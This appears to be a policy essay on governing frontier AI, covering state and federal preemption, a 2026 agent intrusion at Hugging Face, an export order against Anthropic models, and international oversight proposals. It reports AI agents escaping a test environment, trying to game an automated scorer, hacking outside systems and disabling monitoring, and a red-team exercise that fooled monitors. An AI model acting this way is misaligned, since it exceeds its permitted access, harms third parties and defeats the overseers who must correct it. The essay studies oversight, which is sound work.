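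A federal floor and a federal ceiling would both improve oversight in the lenient state, and their effects differ only in the strict one. If a company in the strict state starts breaking its safety plan at a random moment, the next audit is on average three months away under a floor and six months away under a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could have blocked a new six-month rule, because audits are one of the three areas it names. Trahan's rewrite would allow the rule.

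In practice, the strict state's rule would have effects nationwide, because an auditor examines a developer's whole safety programme and the big developers do business in all fifty states. They would face an audit every six months even if the other 49 states required only a yearly one. A floor therefore lets any state raise the standard for the country, much as any one of three overseers could close the pesticide plant. This makes it more likely that a regulator will catch a dangerous practice, but also that one will impose a pointless rule.

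A floor could also lead to duplicate audits. If three strict states each insisted on an auditor it had licensed, the company might pay for six audits a year that all examined the same things. Congress could prevent much of this without a ceiling through mutual recognition, which would let states demand more frequent or more thorough audits but require them to accept one another's auditors. The states would lose some independent evidence, since a single careless auditor could mislead all of them, but three auditors reading the same company documents might not have been very independent anyway.

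### Industry's cost figures and the states' experiments

Companies reasonably complain about conflicting duties. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York's law will allow 72 hours. A company can obey both by following the shorter deadline, but each new state law adds definitions, forms and legal work, and the cost falls hardest on companies too small to have a compliance department. Laws that cover only the largest developers mostly spare these smaller companies.

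The best-known estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, whose chief economist calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI and how much they would gain from it. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of safety rules for a handful of frontier developers. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

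State officials have an interest too, because preemption would take away their powers. In November 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed it, arguing that states need to be able to use existing laws and develop new approaches to AI's risks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They could also point out that Congress had discussed AI safety for years without passing a general law.

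The history of these laws partly supports the argument for letting states experiment. New York copied much of California's law, and Colorado abandoned an approach its own politicians had come to dislike. The June draft in Congress borrowed California's "frontier AI framework", its $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But states can learn from one another mainly about paperwork and cost, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to see within a few years which state's rules prevent them.

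California's position resembles Ireland's under the GDPR. In 2026 the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This gives California a strong reason to be lenient with the two companies, but its attorney general still sued OpenAI.

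### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

- **8–13 July:** The main attack takes place, reaching its peak in the last three days.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
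- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says so publicly.

The victim noticed before any overseer did, and OpenAI took about a week to learn what its own agents had done. The company later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

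Checks before release could not have helped, since the main model involved was an internal research prototype. SB 53 covers internal use, but its duty to report a loss of control applies only when someone dies or is injured. A separate provision on models that deceive their developers might have applied, though it exempts some tests. An intrusion that physically hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the one American safety law then in force for frontier models.

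Many bodies investigated afterwards:

| Body | What it did | Could it force OpenAI to act? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investigated itself and deactivated the main model | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Found the intrusion and published its own account | Only by suing |
| METR and Redwood Research | Studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an industry-wide investigation | It can demand documents and go to court |
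| Alabama | Issued a subpoena | It can go to court |
| California | Issued subpoenas, then sued | It can ask a judge for an order |

Another 15 states jointly demanded that OpenAI preserve its records (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accuses the company of running the model without adequate safeguards or oversight. Republicans were as active as Democrats. Alabama's Attorney General announced the state's subpoena in August, before California had served one (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

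None of these bodies clearly had the power to order an immediate halt to the tests. Federal law makes hacking a crime, but it targets people who break in deliberately, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents. The European Commission was also asking questions, under a law with a research exemption that may or may not cover the tests.

### What METR found and what California claims

At first, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had better evidence than any government. Two of its staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found that some 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked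 so that they could trick it. This corrected most reports, which said the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. The agents could already produce those answers.

The correction matters for prevention because locking up the answers would not have removed the motive. But OpenAI had set the limits of the inquiry. According to METR's summary, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. Because they had little time and a huge amount of text, they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. One of those models had played a small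 part in the attack.

It is a good sign that METR took no payment and that OpenAI invited the team back twice after the first visit proved too short. But an investigator who can examine only the week of an incident, using tools supplied by the company under investigation, can't say how often the same thing has nearly happened.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

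According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that this figure covers incidents the company reported and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One case in the complaint concerns non-public data on Australian government websites.

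OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman objects that the state has singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems during tests. But his objection is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI made misleading promises. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

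California is suing under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. It is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits. More importantly, the state is asking for an order to change how the company tests its models. These older laws offer a stronger remedy than SB 53, which provides only for fines.

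The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the exchange of documents before trial might also produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement could keep much of the evidence private. A case like this can also take years, while the companies release new models every few months.

### An export rule that took a model offline

A month before the intrusion, a federal order had led Anthropic to shut off access to two models within hours. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 widely. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

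The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. An Amazon researcher had reported a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Governments created export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The controls have covered software for decades, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that the rules are designed for transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. They don't fit well with an AI model that answers questions over the internet. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports what it calls the first known American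 use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The legal tool was also poorly suited to the danger. If criminals could misuse Fable 5, American criminals could do so as easily as foreign ones. The order kept the model from American criminals only because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality. The mismatch would be smaller if officials' real concern was a foreign government. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report came from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

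Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It adds that other companies' models could find the same minor software flaws, and that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release. Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, and because the order wasn't public, outsiders could not compare the company's claims with the government's reasons.

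Regulators can have good reason to act early. China grounded the 737 MAX without proof of what had caused the crashes, and it was right. A pause of a few weeks does far less harm than a successful attack on a hospital network. But an aviation authority grounds aircraft under a law written for that purpose, and other authorities can judge the same crashes for themselves. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. That exemption makes sense for missile parts but much less for a product that ordinary businesses depend on.

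The Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again in late June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department then lifted the controls altogether and that access began returning on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days. Other developers now know that the government may do the same to them, but not what would trigger it. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become a rule that nobody debated.

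Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A company may find it easy to support a power that doesn't exist yet, but such a law would improve things for both sides. Officials could stop a dangerous American-made model for American users too, and the company would learn what it had to fix.

### Evaluators who are guests

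Until such a law exists, much of the independent evidence about frontier models comes from evaluators the companies choose to admit. METR has gained more access than most. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. xAI did not take part and faced no penalty for staying out.

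Outside researchers working within a company can find real weaknesses. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. By October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those were different models at a different company, but METR's reassuring judgment may not have held for long.

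Outside reviewers can also criticise the companies that give them access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised it for disclosing alarming facts that the company had no duty to reveal, and was fairly reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

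In November METR tested part of that presumption and concluded that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

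This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary check can produce an unwelcome finding. It also shows the limits of such checks, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would be unlikely to improve safety. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion, and no regulator has a clear right to see the redacted evidence.

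After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder. A September 2026 proposal would go further and embed outside evaluators in the companies permanently.

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which usually keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. An inspector who is there every day can notice a weakened safeguard before an accident, and doesn't depend on the company to decide which weeks to examine. A daily presence could matter even more for AI than for reactors, since a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it.

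An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff may start to share their assumptions, as Boeing's employees did when they approved designs for the FAA. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though the companies would worry about their secrets reaching competitors. A bigger difficulty is that evaluators need the company's consent. A nuclear operator can't remove a resident inspector for writing a critical report, but evaluators know that an AI company can decline to renew their access.

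Companies could not have refused the audits in the June draft, but each would still have hired its own auditor, as shipowners hire classification societies. A better arrangement would have a public body choose the evaluators, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and read the passages that companies remove from the published reports. CAISI has experience testing models and could do this if Congress gave it a legal right of entry. But its parent department is also meant to promote American technology, so it would help if a state such as California could see the same evidence.

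## Frontier AI between countries: existing bodies and proposed ones

In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI got into an Australian government website and reached non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in New York on 23 September, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. California can sue OpenAI, and the European Commission can restrict its models in the EU. Australia has much less influence over how the San Francisco company runs its tests. Several international bodies deal with AI, but none can stop a test or block a release.

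### What the existing bodies do

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all governments. The panel's 40 experts review evidence but don't prescribe policy. Most other arrangements began in smaller groups of countries.

| Body | Writing rules | Inspecting | Investigating accidents | Licensing, punishing or stopping |
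|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No, but reviews the evidence | No | Summarises what others found | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses them | No | No | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Develops shared testing methods | Members test models, mostly by agreement | Members may study incidents | No |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Voluntary code for companies | Publishes companies' own answers | No | No |
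| Council of Europe convention | Binding duties for governments that ratify it | Reviews governments' reports | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | No | No | Passes on warnings | No |

Of the existing bodies, the network of institutes comes closest to carrying out inspections. It has no right of access of its own, so each member depends on its national law or on the developer's consent. The EU's AI Office, a member of the network, can have a model withdrawn, but only from the EU market. Ramos (2026), in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, counts the institutes among the most promising results of the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. She adds that under President Trump the American institute has turned from safety towards national security and competition with other countries.

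The G7 wrote its code of conduct in 2023. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is a binding treaty, but it gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies, and it exempts national defence and most research on systems not yet in use.

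The newest arrangement is between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow* describes their discussions of a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By early October, Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) referred to a narrow deal between them. A warning may prevent one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. Australia is not a party to the deal, so it does not benefit from these warnings.

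China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Ramos says has 38 member countries and concentrates on helping developing countries build and use AI. Many of those countries have had little part in the older bodies. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the UN looked at the seven most important international AI initiatives in 2024 and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while about a hundred states had joined none.

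This activity has produced more principles than practical work. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that nobody has settled who is responsible for testing systems, sharing information and coordinating responses, and that institutes are developing separate methods whose results are hard to compare. Adding more bodies doesn't help much either. Three overseers who can each close a plant are safer than one, but bodies that can only advise, however many there are, leave the decision to the developer and its home government.

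### September 2026 at the United Nations

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations mentioned it. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The Council heard four outside speakers, three of whom run AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for secure channels for governments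 and technical experts to share warnings.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This is a sensible place to look for consensus, but a convention in force since 1975 already bans biological weapons, and it has no inspectors. A second ban would add little without a way to check compliance. Amodei also proposed systems for evaluating models and verifying what states and companies say about them, which would be more useful but much harder to negotiate.

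Britain's foreign secretary argued that governments can't hand the protection of their people to private companies. His speech, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), called for rigorous testing, for governments to see what developers are doing, and for better defences against incidents that testing fails to prevent. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). The United States rejected any global regulator.

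The meeting ended without an agreement (RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*). In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and in principle it could impose a similar duty to regulate AI developers. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto such an order.

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short declaration. The official text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

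1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

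Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, had signed the text at its launch, as had the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed it. The text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

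Even the institution these leaders want would only convene states and would have no power to stop AI development. Agreed thresholds that automatically trigger a meeting could still reduce delays. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026. However, someone other than the developer would have to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, because otherwise a company could postpone the meeting by testing its model badly.

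Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). enikos.gr's *AI* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred a body within the UN but left its form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch told the news agency AWP that this approach was too slow, because a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He said Europe and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about how long an agreement would take, but the laws he has in mind belong to a few powerful jurisdictions, and a country like Kenya would still depend on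 Brussels or Washington to enforce them.

### One central body or many

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already asking whether AI needs a central international organisation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for answers in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They used "centralisation" to mean putting an issue under a single umbrella body.

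A central body can have more influence over governments and other organisations. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental agreements have no such centre, and they have sometimes worked against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the problem.

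Centralisation also saves money and expertise. Small countries can't send delegates to every meeting, and separate organisations have to compete for the same few machine-learning specialists. This argument has become more persuasive since 2020, because even the European Commission has trouble hiring people with the skills to test the most advanced models.

Cihon and colleagues list slowness as a drawback of international agreements. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26 percent tariff cut in eight months, but a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that took that long could arrive several model generations late.

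A central body may also be brittle. Companies that want to influence it have only one organisation to lobby, and if it fails, nothing else may be ready to take over. With many bodies, oversight collapses only if all of them fail at once. But powerful companies and governments can afford to lobby in every forum, while their critics often can't, so dispersing authority doesn't reliably protect against capture.

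The hardest choice is between broad membership and strict rules, because rules that every country accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

Counting members is misleading for AI, as a made-up example shows. Suppose American developers create 60 percent of the risk, Chinese developers 30 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Suppose also that a strict rule halves the risk wherever it applies, while a weak one cuts it by a tenth.

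| Agreement | Total risk removed |
|---|---|
| Strict rule, every country except the United States and China | 5% |
| Weak rule, every country | 10% |
| Strict rule, every country except China | 35% |
| Strict rule, every country | 50% |

An agreement with more than 190 members could therefore do less than a weak one that included the two leaders. The example leaves out the important possibility that a country outside the agreement will speed up when its rivals slow down.

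Cihon and colleagues thought forum shopping could help or harm. Governments were doing it in 2026. The United States preferred bilateral deals and partnerships with friendly countries, while China promoted the UN and its own organisation in Shanghai. This makes common rules less likely, but Finland and Norway benefited from being able to act outside a formal negotiation, where one opponent could have blocked their text. The three researchers concluded that a well-designed central body would be useful, but that a badly designed one could be worse than none because it would hinder better attempts. They expected fragmentation to continue for now.

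Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single international institution to govern AI had faded within a year, because the problems and the parties were too varied for one body. Many people expected overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of AI instead. The Atlantic Council wants the national institutes to form a network that shares methods and incident reports. It compares this network to the internet, which is resilient without a single authority. Bennett School (2026) adds that countries can cooperate while using different methods if those methods achieve the same result.

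Someone still has to judge whether two methods are equivalent. Aviation authorities have long experience with this, yet several missed the fault in the 737 MAX because they relied on the same documents. A network of AI institutes would run a similar risk if every member tested the model version the developer provided and relied on the developer's description of it.

Matthijs Maas, one of the three researchers, later wrote a 600-page book arguing that AI governance should be designed as a set of interacting institutions. Chesterman's review essay objects to how often the book relies on the word "we". Governments control markets, infrastructure and supplies, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. They have different interests and no common plan, so describing a good arrangement doesn't explain why anyone would create it.

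Chesterman thinks major international institutions usually need a crisis before they form. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. The events of 2026 partly support him, since the declaration, the Council meeting and the deal between the United States and China all came within about ten weeks after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. But nobody died in the intrusion, and none of the three created a body with power over a developer.

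### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to give international rules some force without sending inspectors to companies. Under their 2023 plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an international organisation would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own developers. It would work roughly like this:

1. **Standards.** Governments agree on minimum rules for developing and releasing advanced AI.
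2. **National law.** Each country writes the rules into its own law and gives a regulator the job of licensing and supervising developers.
3. **Certification.** The international organisation examines whether the country's laws and regulator meet the standards. It certifies the countries that pass and names those that don't.
4. **Imports.** Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, including goods that contain such AI or depend on it somewhere in their supply chains.
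5. **Exports.** They also refuse to sell uncertified countries what they need to build advanced AI, especially specialised chips.

Suppose a country has one careless developer and nine careful ones. If its regulator ignores the careless firm and the country loses its certificate, all ten firms lose their foreign customers and their supply of chips. The nine careful firms therefore have a reason to demand a stricter regulator. Mexico's well-run airlines similarly suffered with the rest when the FAA downgraded their regulator.

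Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, keeping the same mechanism but giving more detail on how to start quickly and which dangers to cover. Governments could found the organisation within months through a summit declaration instead of a treaty. Its standards could ban models that pose severe biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people can stop the process. To check compliance, the organisation could use data from the companies that supply computing power, and agreements under which leading developers share information directly.

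Trager's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses governments rather than banks and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks often stop dealing with the countries on its blacklist. The task force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

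The task force has an impressive record of changing laws, but the analogy with AI has a serious weakness. Banks obey partly because they fear losing access to US dollars, so much of the task force's power comes from the United States. An AI organisation would have to start despite American opposition. Trager hopes that trade would bring in the United States and China, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, South Korea supplies memory, and Japan and Taiwan provide materials. These countries could seriously damage an uncertified country's AI industry. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so it is difficult to imagine them using this power against it.

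Trager also argues that compliance would be easy to verify because laws are public. A foreign assessor can check whether American law requires companies to report incidents, but reading the law doesn't show whether they do so. ICAO and the IMO, his other models, have the same limitation. ICAO's audits of national authorities did not reveal the problems with the 737 MAX in advance, and the IMO can't prevent a flag state from certifying a tanker in poor condition. The data on computing power would give the organisation some evidence of its own, so that part of the plan deserves more attention than the review of laws.

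### Inspectors and customers

An IAEA for AI would inspect laboratories or data centres instead of relying on governments' laws. Chips and data centres are large, expensive and physical, so inspectors could count them somewhat as they count fuel assemblies. Models would be much harder to inspect because, unlike with plutonium, anyone with access can copy a model in minutes, and there is no agreed measure of how much capability is too much.

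The politics are also less favourable than the comparison suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspections, and an AI inspectorate that exempted the United States and China would have almost nothing to inspect. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Any violation the inspectors found could end up before the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

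Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a third approach, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), in which middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined market only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year, with 5 percent from one country and 40 percent from a coalition. If complying with the rules cost $1 billion a year, the developer would leave the single country, because it would lose only $500 million by doing so. It would comply with the coalition's rules, because leaving would cost it $4 billion.

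| | IAEA for AI | Certified countries | Pooled market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom outsiders examine | Laboratories and data centres | Governments | Companies that want to sell |
| Who could stop a release | Nobody, unless states add the power | National regulators | Each member, in its own market |
| Can it start without the United States and China? | Hardly | Yes, with less leverage | Yes |
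| Main weakness | The leaders won't admit inspectors | A good law may hide a weak regulator | Trade retaliation can split the members |

The middle powers' plan is the easiest to start but probably the hardest to sustain. Washington could threaten tariffs against the most exposed member, as it has done in disputes over aircraft and technology fines, and if one member defected, companies would regain access to part of the market. A member that shuts out the newest models may also have weaker defences against attackers who use them. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke in.

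A market rule could cover more than product safety if members applied it to a company's conduct everywhere. They could, for example, refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't let outsiders examine its internal tests. A rule about products alone would not have covered the Australian and Hugging Face intrusions, which involved agents rather than products on sale in those markets.

### Models that nobody can recall

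American and Chinese developers can ignore most of these plans as long as their governments do not join them. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Ramos cites, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China produced 35. Private investment in AI was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. A developer that disliked a country's rules would not have to move, because it already works in one of the two countries that no outside body can compel.

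Open-weight models offer a more complete way to avoid oversight. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. When the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could cut off its customers within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. If people had instead downloaded 200,000 copies, no order could have shut them off this way. Even if 99.9 percent of those copies were deleted in response to an order, 200 would remain, probably including the ones that worried the government most.

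Import bans and certificates have little effect on a model that anyone can download. A hospital in a certified country would refuse to use an uncertified model, but a criminal there would download it anyway. Controls on chips apply earlier, when a developer trains the model. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) accepts that these controls help limit who can reach the frontier, but argues that they do much less to contain the spread of less advanced models, as open models multiply and people learn to run them more efficiently. An overseer would therefore have to act before a model is published. After that, it can only help potential victims prepare. If open models trail the best closed ones by several months, tests of the closed models could give defenders about that much warning.

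Open weights prevent overseers from controlling a model once it is downloaded, but they also protect its users from a foreign government's decisions. A country with no frontier developer can keep using a downloaded model even if Washington or Beijing would prefer otherwise. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His company profits from the popularity of the open models it distributes, but it also had a recent example. It had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

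For most models, the benefits of publishing the weights are worth the risks. Publication is hard to defend for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm from one bad user could outweigh the benefits to all the others. An international rule could therefore leave most open models alone but require independent testing for a few specific dangers before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable one.

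### The case against international control

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives will regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, so governments should share good practice and develop their own expertise. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

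Kratsios has a point about expertise, since a new UN regulator would know far less than the developers and might write rules for last year's models. Voters also have more influence over a national parliament than over an international secretariat. But the US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and Australians can't vote for its members. National control protects people from foreign systems only if the developer's country takes harm to foreigners seriously.

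Another objection comes from people who would welcome restraint if it were possible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments won't slow down a technology they associate with survival and military advantage when they can't confirm that their rivals are slowing down too. This is a strong argument against a pause that rests on promises, but a weaker one against small agreements whose violation would do the other side little harm. It is also a reason to work on verification, since trust is unlikely to develop before verification is possible.

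*How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution, recommends starting with small steps. American and Chinese experts would compare testing methods and safeguards without binding commitments, and would keep export controls and open models out of the talks. These exchanges might later grow into a wider network. The paper recommends that the network manage technical risks rather than pursue global regulation, which makes it easier to accept but also means it could never order a stop.

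Staying out of international forums also has drawbacks. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China gains influence through UN forums and cheap open models, even if much of its diplomacy is for show, and that the United States should take part in these forums to protect its own interests. This argument may persuade American officials who have no interest in global safety rules.

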